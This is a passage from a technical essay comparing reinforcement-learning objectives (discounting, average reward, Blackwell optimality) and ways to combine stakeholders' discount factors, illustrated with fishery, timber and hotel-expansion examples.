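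The stationary weights also change with the policy, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. In Solms's invented example, one policy has lower costs than another from every state but a worse stationary average, because it spends 80% of its time in the highest-cost state. The same reversal occurs in the restockable fishery. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to deplete the stock and never restock. It is worth 118 million from the stocked state and 20 million from the depleted state, compared with 50 million and −50 million for a policy that conserves and restocks. But in the long run the depleting policy spends all its time in the depleted state, so its stationary average is 20 million, against 50 million for the other. The stationary average leaves out the initial windfall. A designer who adopts it has chosen average reward, even if the formula still contains a γ.

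### The reply from a known starting point

A defender of discounting can reply that a starting distribution also gives a single number. The designer weights each state by how likely the process is to start there, rather than by how often the agent visits it. In the fleet example at γ = 0.5, the fine net then scores higher if the chance of starting in the north is below 20%, and otherwise the coarse net does at least as well.

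Naik and colleagues answer that this gives undue importance to the early part of the agent's life, since a continuing task may never return to its starting states. With some other fixed weighting, the agent has to maximise short-term reward from states the designer picked. They accept that this could be useful in some applications, but regard it as a different problem.

Their answer is convincing for software that routes internet traffic for years, where the first day matters no more than any other. It is weaker for a fishery, because the managers know that the stock is healthy today and must decide what to do with it. The discounted value from today's state is a well-defined objective that ranks every policy a neural network can represent, so discounting can define an optimisation problem, contrary to the paper's title. The remaining objection, that this objective gives early years too much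 weight, is a claim about time preference and cannot be settled by a theorem about function approximation.

When the policy is too simple, fixing the starting point can make choices inconsistent over time. A fleet that starts in the south at γ = 0.5 chooses the fine net. A year later it is in the north, and the same calculation leads it to choose the coarse net, although it has learned nothing new. Exponential discounting is normally dynamically consistent, but restricting the fleet to such simple policies breaks that property here. Maximising average reward leads to the coarse net in both years.

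### Average reward as a welfare criterion

Average reward treats late years the same as early ones, as people who reject pure time preference want. But over an unlimited future, it gives no weight to any finite run of years. Suppose the managers close the fishery for 50 years and then earn 5 million a year. The closure costs 250 million and takes away a generation's livelihood, but the long-run average is still 5 million, the same as if they had earned 5 million a year from the start. Ranking the two policies equally conflicts with the Pareto principle, which ranks an outcome higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

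The bias does include the loss. It is −250 million for the closure and zero for the open fishery. A designer can therefore look for the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be best for every γ close enough to 1, also breaks ties in gain.

Neither remedy helps when the gains differ slightly. If the closure raised later income from 5 million to 5.01 million a year, maximizing average reward would require it, although the extra income would take 25,000 years to repay the loss. Arrow objected that impartiality between generations could require ruinous sacrifices, and average reward sets no limit on them. With welfare rewards, even a δ of 0.1% would be enough to reject this closure.

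The rewards should also measure welfare, not money. Averaging money gives a pound a century from now the same weight as a pound today, which amounts to a yearly discount rate of zero. With η = 1 and growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule then implies a δ of about −2%, so the welfare of later, richer people would count for more than that of people alive now.

Average reward also fails if the process is certain to end eventually. Suppose the model includes a 1% chance each year that the fishery closes for good and yields nothing afterwards. Every policy then has a long-run average of zero, so conserving the fish scores the same as depleting them. The designer can instead add up the undiscounted rewards, because the expected total is finite.

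These problems matter little for a warehouse or a queue that soon settles into a routine, because the early losses are small and brief. They matter much more when settling takes decades and the people who live through that period don't share in the later benefits.

### Why irreversible harm breaks the usual equation

Restocking made the average-reward equation solvable. In the original fishery, depletion is permanent, so the gain is 5 million from the stocked state and 2 million from the depleted one. No single g can satisfy the equation for both states, because the depleted state requires g = 2, and the stocked state then requires 2 + h(stocked) to be at least 5 + h(stocked), which is impossible.

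Many average-reward algorithms assume that this case doesn't occur. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) classifies problems by which states can follow which. The two versions of the fishery fit the main classes as follows.

| Class | Requirement | Restockable fishery | Permanent depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Each fixed policy settles into the same set of states from every start | No | No |
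| Communicating | From any state, some policy leads to any other | Yes | No |
| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good | Yes | No |
| Multichain | None | Yes | Yes |

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, point out that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions falls outside the weakly communicating class. Such problems need two equations, solved in order:

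g(state) = the largest, over all actions, of expected g(next state)

g(state) + h(state) = the largest, over the actions that achieve the first maximum, of [ reward now + expected h(next state) ]

The first equation rules out any action that lowers the best long-run average still available, and the second ranks the remaining actions. Depleting the fishery lowers that average from 5 million to 2 million, so the first equation rules it out, however large the immediate windfall.

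Irreversibility also weakens Naik and colleagues' argument. When the gain depends on the starting state, each policy has a separate average reward for each starting state, and one policy can again be better from some states and worse from others. Lee and Ryu recover a single number by averaging over a starting distribution, the same step that Naik and colleagues reject for discounting. Average reward therefore loses its main theoretical advantage in problems with permanent harm, where the treatment of the future often matters most.

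Each number in the list is an average over the places where the process may end up, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a 10% chance of eventually leaving the fishery depleted has a gain of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 million, whether the collapse comes next year or in a thousand years. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the theory of start-dependent gains to problems with uncertain transition probabilities, where the designer judges a policy by its worst case. Earlier analyses assumed that each policy's gain was the same from every start.

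### What recent algorithms assume

The best experimental results come from tasks without lasting harm. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts a widely used discounted algorithm to average reward and tests it on six simulated robots, with 20 random seeds for each. The adapted algorithm learned faster and scored higher than three earlier average-reward algorithms, which made no meaningful progress on some of the harder robots.

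The paper also shows that tuning γ can matter a lot. On a swimming robot, the discounted version did poorly at the default of 0.99 and solved the task only after careful tuning. This is good evidence that average reward can spare engineers a difficult search. It has little bearing on the fishery, because the theory assumes that the agent can move between all the states under every policy.

Some of these robots can fall over, which ends the attempt. To make the task continuing, the program returns the robot to the start and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. Earlier work used a fixed penalty of 100, while Adamczyk and colleagues set it to a rolling average of ordinary rewards. Modeling a fishery's depletion this way would be a serious mistake, because the agent could profit by emptying the stock every year. If it earned 100 million each time, paid a penalty of 5 million and received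 a full fishery again, it would average 95 million a year.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lets a designer put a formal rule ahead of reward. The algorithm first maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, then maximises average reward among the policies that achieve that maximum. It learns in a single run without resets. The paper proves that it converges in communicating problems and extends the results to weakly communicating ones.

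The method accepts only rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Keep returning to a full stock" qualifies, but "never deplete the stock" doesn't, because a single year of depletion violates it. The closest permitted rule is "from some date on, never deplete the stock again", which allows any amount of depletion before that date.

Lee and Ryu do cover irreversible problems. They derive the first policy gradient theorem for general multichain problems, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy's action probabilities to raise its average reward. But their guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that give every action some positive probability, which makes it worthless in the fishery. An agent with even a 0.1% chance of depleting the stock each year will eventually do so, and its long-run average is 2 million rather than the 5 million it would get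 if that chance were exactly zero. Every policy in their comparison averages 2 million, so an agent that depletes the stock at once counts as optimal.

Lee and Ryu note that this problem isn't limited to their algorithm, because deep learning agents with a standard softmax output also give every action some probability. Discounting handles the problem better. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a 0.1% yearly chance of depletion is worth about 482 million, compared with 298 million for depleting immediately, because the policy usually keeps the fish for centuries. A designer using average reward can avoid the problem by removing the depleting action from the agent's options.

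An agent using Yu and Heidt's algorithm can choose never to deplete the fishery. The algorithm divides the states into regions that the agent can move around in freely, learns the best average reward in each, and determines whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it. In the fishery, the stocked state averages 5 million and the depleted state 2 million, so the agent stays in the stocked state. Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm takes a finite time to find a policy with the best average reward. To their knowledge, theirs are the first algorithms for general multichain problems that need almost no model of the environment and don't reduce the problem to a discounted one.

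The policy that the basic algorithm finds may still do great damage on the way to a better region. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent can take a direct route with a reward of −K or a longer one with a reward of 2, and both lead to the same long-run average of 1. The basic algorithm looks for the quickest route, so it takes the direct one however large K is. Yu and Heidt therefore add a version that also aims for a nearly optimal bias. It estimates the bias by discounting with a factor close to 1, but uses the factor only for computation.

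Their algorithms require advance knowledge of which states can follow which actions, though not of how likely each transition is. A designer can specify the possible transitions for a two-state fishery, but not for an ecosystem with an undiscovered tipping point. They suggest that an agent could learn these transitions by exploring, but exploring a real fishery may deplete it. The agent therefore has to explore in a simulator, which contains only the tipping points its builders already know about. The guarantees in both 2026 papers on irreversible problems also depend on a table with an entry for every state, whereas Naik and colleagues recommend average reward mainly for problems too large for such a table.

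## Blackwell optimality: policies that stay best as discounting vanishes

Average reward gives no weight to losses that last for a limited time, such as 50 years without a catch. A designer who wants to count those losses but sees no reason to discount can look for a policy that stays best as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state at every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. Grand-Clément and Petrik suggest it for problems with "no natural, or known, discount factor", so it can look like a way to avoid choosing one.

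### Why finite problems have such a policy

With finitely many states and actions, the best policy changes at only finitely many values of γ, so a policy that is best just above the last of these values stays best all the way to 1. In the fishery, the last change is at γ = 95/98, so conserving the stock is Blackwell optimal.

The argument can fail with infinitely many states. Suppose a stand of timber is worth 100t/(t+1) million at age t, and the owner can fell it once. Waiting another year pays if γ is above 1 − 1/(t+1)², so the best felling age is about 10 years at γ = 0.99 and about 100 years at γ = 0.9999. No policy is Blackwell optimal, because however late a policy fells the trees, waiting longer is better at some γ closer to 1, and a policy that never fells them earns nothing.

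Risk aversion also complicates Blackwell optimality. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study an agent that maximises (1/λ) ln E[e^(λS)], where S is the discounted total reward and a negative λ makes the agent avoid gambles. Because discounting shrinks later rewards, the agent is less averse to gambling with them, and its effective risk parameter at step n is λγⁿ. The best action in a state can then depend on the time step, so comparing a finite list of policies that ignore the time step is no longer enough. A weaker result still holds, which is that for any given step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the optimal discounted policy uses at that step is also best for the long-run risk-adjusted average. It assumes that the process keeps mixing its states, which permanent depletion would prevent.

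### Average first, then bias, then timing

As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value depends on its gain first, its bias second, and a series of smaller terms after that. The series is simplest in terms of the discount rate per step, r = (1−γ)/γ. If we multiply every value by γ, which doesn't affect any ranking, then for small r

γ × value = gain/r + bias + c₁r + c₂r² + …

For the fishery, conserving gives 5/r and depleting gives 2/r + 98 − 98r + …. When r is small enough, the difference in gain outweighs the other terms. If two policies have the same gain, their ranking depends on the bias, and if the biases are also equal, it depends on c₁.

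This order breaks the tie in average reward between keeping the fishery open and closing it for 50 years. Closing it has the lower bias, so of the two policies only keeping it open can be Blackwell optimal. The discounted value of keeping it open is higher by 5(1−γ⁵⁰)/(1−γ) million, which is positive at every γ and approaches 250 million as γ approaches 1.

The next term, c₁, depends on when rewards arrive. Suppose the fishery can collect a single grant of 10 million either this year or next year, with no other consequences. Both policies have the same gain and the same bias, since each collects the same extra 10 million. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define each further term by replacing the reward with minus the previous term and recalculating the bias. If the managers take the grant now, the 10 million is still to be collected at the start of the first year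 only, so c₁ is −10. If they wait, it is still to be collected at the start of both years, so c₁ is −20. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore takes the money now, even though nobody has set a positive discount rate.

The comparison needs only finitely many terms. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, recall a classical result that in a problem with n states, a policy that is best up to the term in r^(n−2) is Blackwell optimal. For the two-state fishery, gain and bias are therefore enough. They also show that when nothing is random, the number of terms needed grows roughly with the square root of n, provided the rewards aren't too large.

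### One policy's threshold and the Blackwell discount factor

A designer who wants to find a Blackwell-optimal policy with an ordinary discounted algorithm needs to know the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw, the level above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This is easily confused with the level above which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays best. Exceeding that second level is not enough, because other policies may tie with the Blackwell-optimal one and the algorithm may return any of them.

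Grand-Clément and Petrik's three-action example shows that the two thresholds can differ. All three actions have a gain of zero, and their biases are 1, −2 and 8/9, so action 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. Action 1 is optimal at every γ above its own threshold of 1/2, but γ_bw is 3/4 because action 3 ties with action 1 at that value, and an algorithm run there could return action 3. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, earlier work often overlooked this difference and implied that any γ above the first threshold was enough to guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy.

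In the fishery, both thresholds are 95/98. A solver that finds the exact discounted optimum therefore also finds the Blackwell-optimal policy when the yearly discount rate is below 3.16%.

### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer who doesn't know γ_bw can still use an upper bound on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one that needs no assumption about which states can follow which. It applies to a problem with n states in which every probability and reward is a whole number divided by m, and the whole numbers for the rewards are at most r_∞ in size. Then γ_bw is less than 1 − η, where

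η = 1 / [ 2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N ]

N = 2n − 1

L = 2n × r_∞ × m^(2n) × 4ⁿ

The proof turns a tie between two policies into a polynomial equation in γ. The polynomial has degree N and, after scaling, integer coefficients, and L bounds the sum of their absolute values. It also has a root at γ = 1, and distinct roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so no tie can occur within η of 1.

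A problem with two states, probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, and rewards of at most 1/2 in size has m = 2 and r_∞ = 1. Then N = 3, L = 1,024, and η is about 10⁻¹¹, so the designer would have to set γ to about 0.99999999999. With yearly steps, this two-state problem would have an effective horizon of 100 billion years, roughly seven times the age of the universe.

Later work shows that most of this caution was unnecessary. Gaubert and colleagues used stronger results on how close the roots can be to 1 to put the safe value for the same case at about 0.9987. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 0.96 in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They also corrected a theorem behind one of the 2025 paper's other bounds, but the correction doesn't affect the bound used here.

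The newest improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. If a policy isn't the best at some γ, then changing its action in just one state can improve it. It is therefore enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, and these comparisons lead to simpler polynomials. In the fishery, conserving is at least as good as depleting when

3 − 95r ≥ 0

A positive root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be smaller than 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient. Here H is 95, so the tie can't occur at a rate below 1/190, or 0.53%. The actual tie is at 3/95. When we don't know the polynomial, Allamigeon and colleagues bound H using the number of states n, the common denominator M of the probabilities and the size W of the largest reward, measured in whole numbers. Every rate r below this value is then safe:

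1 / [ 4 × W × M^(n−1) × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fishery has n = 2, M = 1 and W = 100, which gives 1/1,200.

| | Small example: γ is safe above | Fishery: yearly rate is safe below |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from 2023 | 1 − 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000000000004% |
| Bound from 2025 | 0.9987 | 0.007% |
| Bound from 2026 | 0.96 | 0.083% |
| Exact threshold | depends on the details | 3.16% |

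Even the best bound becomes useless as problems grow. With 20 states, probabilities in whole percentages and rewards of up to 100, it guarantees that optimal policies are Blackwell optimal only for discount rates below about 10⁻⁴⁶. Most of this deterioration is unavoidable, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct problems in which γ_bw is that close to 1.

A fishery restoration project illustrates this construction. Each attempt costs the fishery 1 million and must pass five stages in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Failure at any stage sends the project back to the start, while success brings 1 million a year forever. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying, but this is better than giving up only at yearly discount rates below about 0.001%. On average, the managers would pay for 100,000 attempts over more than 100,000 years before they saw any benefit.

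A designer who knows the model can skip the worst-case bounds. The designer can compare a candidate policy with every policy that differs from it in one state, write each comparison as a polynomial in r, and find the roots. If the candidate does at least as well in every comparison when r is very small, it is Blackwell optimal, and it remains optimal at any rate below the smallest positive root. In the three-action example, this method gives the exact γ_bw.

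### Algorithms for finding the policy

The simplest method is to solve an ordinary discounted problem at a γ above the bound. Many common algorithms slow down in proportion to 1/(1−γ) or worse, so this is practical only if the bound is not too close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming does better in theory, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, which grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

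Other methods avoid choosing a γ. One solves a sequence of equations for the gain, the bias and the later terms, using three linear programs at each stage. It runs in polynomial time, but Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation. Another treats γ as a symbol and compares policies term by term. Gaubert and colleagues cite an example in which this takes exponential time in two-player games, even without randomness.

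Small changes to the rewards may remove such bad cases. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy until no change helps. Their version restarts at discount factors of the form 1 − e^(−k), such as 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95. They let an adversary choose the rewards, add a little random noise, and prove that the average running time is then polynomial. The result covers only deterministic problems. They cite earlier work showing that noise doesn't guarantee a polynomial average running time for policy iteration when transitions are random, as they are in the restoration project.

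### Learning the policy from data

All these methods assume that the designer knows the rewards and probabilities. Boone and Tuynman ask what an agent can learn when it has to estimate them. We can read their main example as a fleet with two fishing grounds. The fleet earns 2 million a year if it stays in the north and 2 + θ million if it stays in the south. It earns 3 million in a year it moves north and nothing in a year it moves south. The only unknown is θ, which is close to zero.

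If θ is positive, the fleet should settle in the south, because the gain is higher there. If θ is negative, it should settle in the north. If θ is zero, the gains are equal, and the north is better because its bias is higher. Each case has one best policy, but the agent can't always know which case it is in, because a finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is not zero but can't prove that it is.

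A naive agent would choose the policy that is best under its current estimates. When θ is zero, random errors in those estimates would repeatedly make it go south. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied when the estimated difference between them is below a tolerance, and then compares their biases. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which shrinks slowly enough that estimation error eventually falls well below it. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality.

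But it may never be possible to confirm that the agent has succeeded. A designer might want the agent to stop and declare, with 95% confidence, that its policy is optimal. Boone and Tuynman prove that a reliable stopping rule can do this in finite time only if the problem has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning one whose own gain and bias satisfy the average-reward optimality equations. They also provide a rule that does stop in that case. The uniqueness condition is the same whether the designer wants the best average reward or full Blackwell optimality.

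When θ is zero, the fleet has two Bellman-optimal policies. Settling in the north has a bias of 0 from the north and 1 from the south, while settling in the south has biases of −2 and 0. The northern policy is better from both grounds. The southern policy still satisfies the Bellman equations because, under its biases, a single move north is worth only 1 million (3 million now minus a later deficit of 2 million), while staying earns 2 million.

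The restockable fishery is easier. With a gain of 5 and a bias of −100 in the depleted state, conserving beats depleting by 5 million in the equation for the stocked state, and restocking beats waiting by 3 million in the equation for the depleted state. Neither equation has a tie, so the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, and an agent can eventually certify that it has found that policy.

These results require a communicating process, so they don't cover problems where a resource can be permanently depleted. The algorithm also explores by choosing actions at random, which would empty a real fishery almost at once. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies instead, and a designer would usually lose little by accepting one. But in some problems, a tiny error in the estimated average changes what happens to people for decades.

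### Ranking infinite futures

Economists faced the same problem in ranking endless streams of welfare without discounting. In the 1960s Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and others proposed the overtaking criterion, under which one stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some date onwards. Conserving the fishery beats depleting it by this test, because the running total under conservation moves ahead in year 33 and stays ahead.

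For some pairs of streams, the lead keeps changing. Suppose one plan for a fishery earns $5 million, $2 million, $5 million, $2 million and so on in successive years, while another earns $3 million in the first year and then starts the same cycle. The first plan's total is $2 million ahead after every odd year and $1 million behind after every even year, so neither plan permanently overtakes the other.

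In 2018 Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld proposed limit-discounted utilitarianism, which can rank these plans. It compares them by the limit of the difference between their discounted totals as γ approaches 1. Here the limit is 0.5 million in favour of the first plan, because the second plan pays 3 million in compensation for a one-year delay to a cycle worth 3.5 million a year on average. For policies in a finite decision process, this criterion gives the same ranking as comparing gain first and then bias.

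Two principles seem essential for anyone who rejects time preference: the Pareto principle and anonymity, which requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the ranking unchanged. Anonymity has to be limited to finitely many swaps. Suppose a stream has a welfare of 1 in every even year and 0 in every odd year. Because it has infinitely many of each, we could rearrange it to have a 1 in the first year as well as in every even year. The Pareto principle ranks the rearranged stream higher, but unlimited anonymity would rank the two equally.

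Even in this limited form, the two principles conflict with other reasonable demands:

- Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking can satisfy both and also be continuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes in welfare never cause a sudden reversal.
- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no formula can satisfy both by giving each stream a number, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.
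- Complete rankings that satisfy both do exist, but William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that nobody can write one down. Their existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

A finite decision process avoids the second and third problems because the designer doesn't have to rank all possible streams. There are finitely many policies that choose one action per state, and at least one of them is Blackwell optimal, meaning it has the highest discounted value of any policy at all whenever γ is close enough to 1. The designer can compare the gains and biases of these policies with ordinary arithmetic, then easily assign each policy a number that reflects its rank.

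Diamond's problem comes back as soon as the rewards are uncertain. Suppose that closing the fishery for 50 years raises its later income from 5 million a year to 5 + ε million. For any positive ε, closure has the higher gain and is Blackwell optimal, but at ε = 0 it is worse by 250 million. The Blackwell discount factor jumps as well. Closure is better above a γ of about 0.99996 when ε is 0.01 million and above about 0.9999996 when ε is 0.0001 million, but it is not better at any γ when ε is 0.

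Blackwell optimality also violates anonymity, though only in ties. If the 10 million grant benefits whoever is alive when it arrives, taking it this year instead of next year swaps the outcomes of two generations. Anonymity requires indifference to that swap, but Blackwell optimality favours the earlier generation. This preference is the weakest possible one, since later people never lose more than earlier people gain. A designer who wants full anonymity can stop after comparing the bias, as Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion does, and settle any remaining ties another way.

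### Whether the criterion is neutral

Because Blackwell optimality doesn't require a choice of γ, a designer might present it as neutral between people who would choose different values. The closure shows that this can be badly wrong. If closing for 50 years raises later income from 5 to 5.01 million a year, the closure is Blackwell optimal. At a given γ, it is better than staying open only if

5.01 × γ⁵⁰ > 5

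This requires a γ above about 0.99996, or a yearly discount rate below 0.004%. Even Stern's 0.1% is 25 times too high. A designer who adopts Blackwell optimality here sides with people who set the rate at or very near zero.

The natural objection is that two generations of fishers would lose their entire livelihood so that later ones could earn 0.2% more. A defender can answer that an unlimited number of later years would benefit. This answer is consistent for someone who accepts both a zero δ and the duty to maximise total welfare, but the arguments about excessive sacrifice apply to it in full. It also assumes that the fishery will still exist, and that the model will still describe it, in 25,000 years, when the extra income has repaid the loss. If income varies by about 1 million from year to year, estimating the average to within 0.005 million would take some 40,000 years of catches,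 so nobody could know that the predicted improvement was real.

A better reply is to include in the model the chance that the fishery disappears for good. Suppose that chance is 0.1% each year. Every policy then has zero gain, so policies are ranked by their bias, which here equals the expected undiscounted total reward. Staying open is worth 5,000 million and the closure about 4,766 million, so staying open is Blackwell optimal. The designer has to defend the 0.1% as an honest estimate, because the closure would be optimal again if the risk were below about 0.004%.

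Someone who thinks the sacrifice is wrong even if the fishery lasts forever can limit what the agent may take from people in any one year, then look for a Blackwell-optimal policy among those that stay within that limit.

The claim of neutrality is correct in problems where γ_bw is below every discount factor that anyone in the dispute defends, because the Blackwell-optimal policy is then best under all of them. In the original fishery, without the option of closure, everyone who discounts money at less than 3.16% a year agrees on conserving the stock. A designer who uses Blackwell optimality should therefore calculate γ_bw and report the corresponding yearly rate. Nordhaus's rate and the 7% rate in American guidance are above a threshold of 3.16%, and nearly everyone's rate is above a threshold of 0.004%.

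### Chichilnisky's compromise

In 1996 Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a rule that gives lasting weight to both the near and the distant future. She objected to fixed discount factors because, when one stream of welfare is preferred to another, changes after some late enough date can't reverse that preference. She called this a dictatorship of the present. She also objected to the opposite extreme, which average reward represents. Blackwell optimality is close to that extreme, since early losses count only when the averages are equal.

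Her rule adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run. For a fishery agent, one version would be

(1−w) × (1−γ) × discounted total + w × average reward

The factor 1−γ converts the discounted total into an amount per year, and w is the weight on the long-run average. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.5, keeping the fishery open scores 5. Closing it now scores about 4.02, because the discounted part falls to 3.03 while the average rises only to 5.01. Under this compromise, keeping the fishery open scores higher than closing it now for any w up to about 0.995.

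The rule has trouble with plans to close the fishery later. If the managers schedule the closure for 1,000 years from now, discounting makes the loss negligible, but the long-run average still rises to 5.01. The score is about 5.005, which is higher than the score for never closing. Scheduling the closure for 2,000 years from now scores higher still, so there is no best date. When the 1,000 years are up, postponing again scores higher by the same calculation, so the rule is not dynamically consistent. The managers can avoid this by letting the agent choose only between closing now and never closing, in which case it keeps the fishery open.

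## Combining the discount factors of several stakeholders

Many agents serve several people who disagree about how much the future counts, and often no public body or other authority can set one discount factor for them all. The designer could average their discount factors and give the agent the result, or have the agent calculate each plan's value to each person, using that person's own factor, and add up the values. These two methods can lead to opposite decisions.

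Suppose two communities share the fishery and each receives the full benefits in the model, but the patient community uses a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and the impatient one uses 0.95. The average is 0.965, just below the switching point of 0.969, so an agent with the average factor depletes the stock. If the agent instead adds the two communities' values for each policy, conserving is worth 250 million to the patient community and 100 million to the impatient one, or 350 million in total. Depleting is worth 198 million and 138 million, or 336 million, so the agent conserves.

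Averaging the two communities' weights gives a different result from averaging their discount factors because the patient community's weights shrink more slowly. A reward 50 years away has a weight of 0.36 for the patient community and 0.08 for the other, which averages 0.22. The average discount factor, 0.965, gives the same reward a weight of only 0.17.

Adding values gives the patient community more influence on the total, though, because a steady million a year is worth 50 million to it and 20 million to the impatient community. If the designer multiplies each community's values by 1−γ, so that a steady income counts equally for both, depleting scores 10.9 and conserving scores 10.0. Bahmani and colleagues point out that a designer can build any such weights into the rewards, so their method for adding values works with either scale, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

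### A plan that is best only if nobody reopens it

The main example of Bahmani and colleagues is a hotel that pays its two owners, Alice and Bob, $3 million each per year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion each of them loses $1 million, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's yearly factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The values in millions are

| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
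|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. Postponing the expansion by a year gives each owner an extra 4 million in that year (3 instead of −1) and costs each 7 million in the next (−1 instead of 6). They should therefore expand in the first year for which the next year's combined weight is more than 4/7, or 0.571, of that year's. The combined weights are 2 for this year, 1 for next year, and 5/9 and 1/3 for the two years after that. The ratios between successive weights are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60, so the ratio first exceeds 0.571 after two years. It keeps rising towards 2/3 because Bob's weight shrinks faster than Alice's.

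An agent with the average factor, 1/2, would never expand the hotel, because 1/2 is below 4/7.

An agent that adds values but replans every year also never expands the hotel. In the first year it plans to wait two years. A year later the hotel is in the same state, and if the agent again gives this year's rewards full weight for both owners, it repeats the calculation and plans to wait two more years. It keeps postponing because it measures delay from a new starting point each year, not because it has learned anything new or made an arithmetical mistake. The owners end up with 13.5 million in total instead of 14.11 million.

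The example assumes that the owners split every year's profit equally. If Alice had savings, she could buy Bob's half for 4.5 million, which is what his favourite plan is worth to him. She could then expand at once and keep all the profit, which is worth 22 million to her, or 17.5 million after paying Bob. Both would do at least as well as under any plan in the table. Bahmani and colleagues cite 1999 work by Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner on a similar exchange in repeated games, where patient players accept less early on in return for more later. A designer should look for such a trade before imposing a compromise, but no such trade is possible when the benefits are years of healthy life or some of the people are unborn.

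### Memory and computation

The hotel agent has to know how many years have passed to carry out the best plan. Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent in a finite problem needs no other memory. There is always a best plan that chooses each action from the current state and the number of steps taken so far, without randomising. After finitely many steps, this plan depends only on the current state.

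A designer might prefer a simpler policy that depends only on the state. Such a policy can do better by randomising. If the owners expand with a probability of 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67 million, higher than for always expanding or never expanding but lower than for the plan with a counter. (The paper attaches the 1/4 to the other action, but the payoffs give 13.67 only this way round.)

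Simple policies are also harder to find. Deciding whether any simple policy reaches a given total welfare is NP-hard, even with two people who receive identical rewards. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses people with discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4 and a choice that gives a reward of -1 now and 1 in every later step. The choice lowers total welfare if the agent faces it after two steps and raises it after three. A policy without a counter must make the same choice in both cases, and finding the best compromise across many such states amounts to solving a standard logic puzzle.

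With a counter, the problem becomes easier. The algorithm first finds the best policy for the most patient person, using the others' preferences, in order of patience, to break ties. This is the long-run policy, because any gain to a less patient person eventually counts for less than a loss to a more patient one. The algorithm then calculates what each person would gain or lose by departing from it. In the hotel example, the long-run policy is to expand. If they wait one year, Alice loses 0.67 million and Bob gains 1.67 million, a net gain of 1.00 million. Waiting a second year adds a net 0.11 million, since Alice loses 0.44 million and Bob gains 0.56 million. Waiting a third year would lose a net 0.11 million. Expanding immediately is worth 13 million in total, so waiting two years is worth 14.11 million. In larger problems, the algorithm treats each early year separately and works backwards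 from the last of them.

The algorithm takes polynomial time only if the discount factors are not too close together. When two people are almost equally patient, the less patient one's gains take a long time to fade relative to the other's. In one family of examples in the paper, the algorithm must plan 762 steps for factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, and 120,324 steps for factors that differ only in the fifth decimal place, though the answer is still correct. Yearly rates of 1% and 2% cause no difficulty with yearly steps. Daily steps require 365 times as many steps to cover the same number of years, so a designer may want to plan the early decisions on a coarser timescale. In tests on random problems with two people and up to 2,000 states, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

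### Why the group can't have a fixed factor of its own

The hotel owners receive the same rewards and differ only in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers people or objectives that also want different things. An agent can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values gives

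| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

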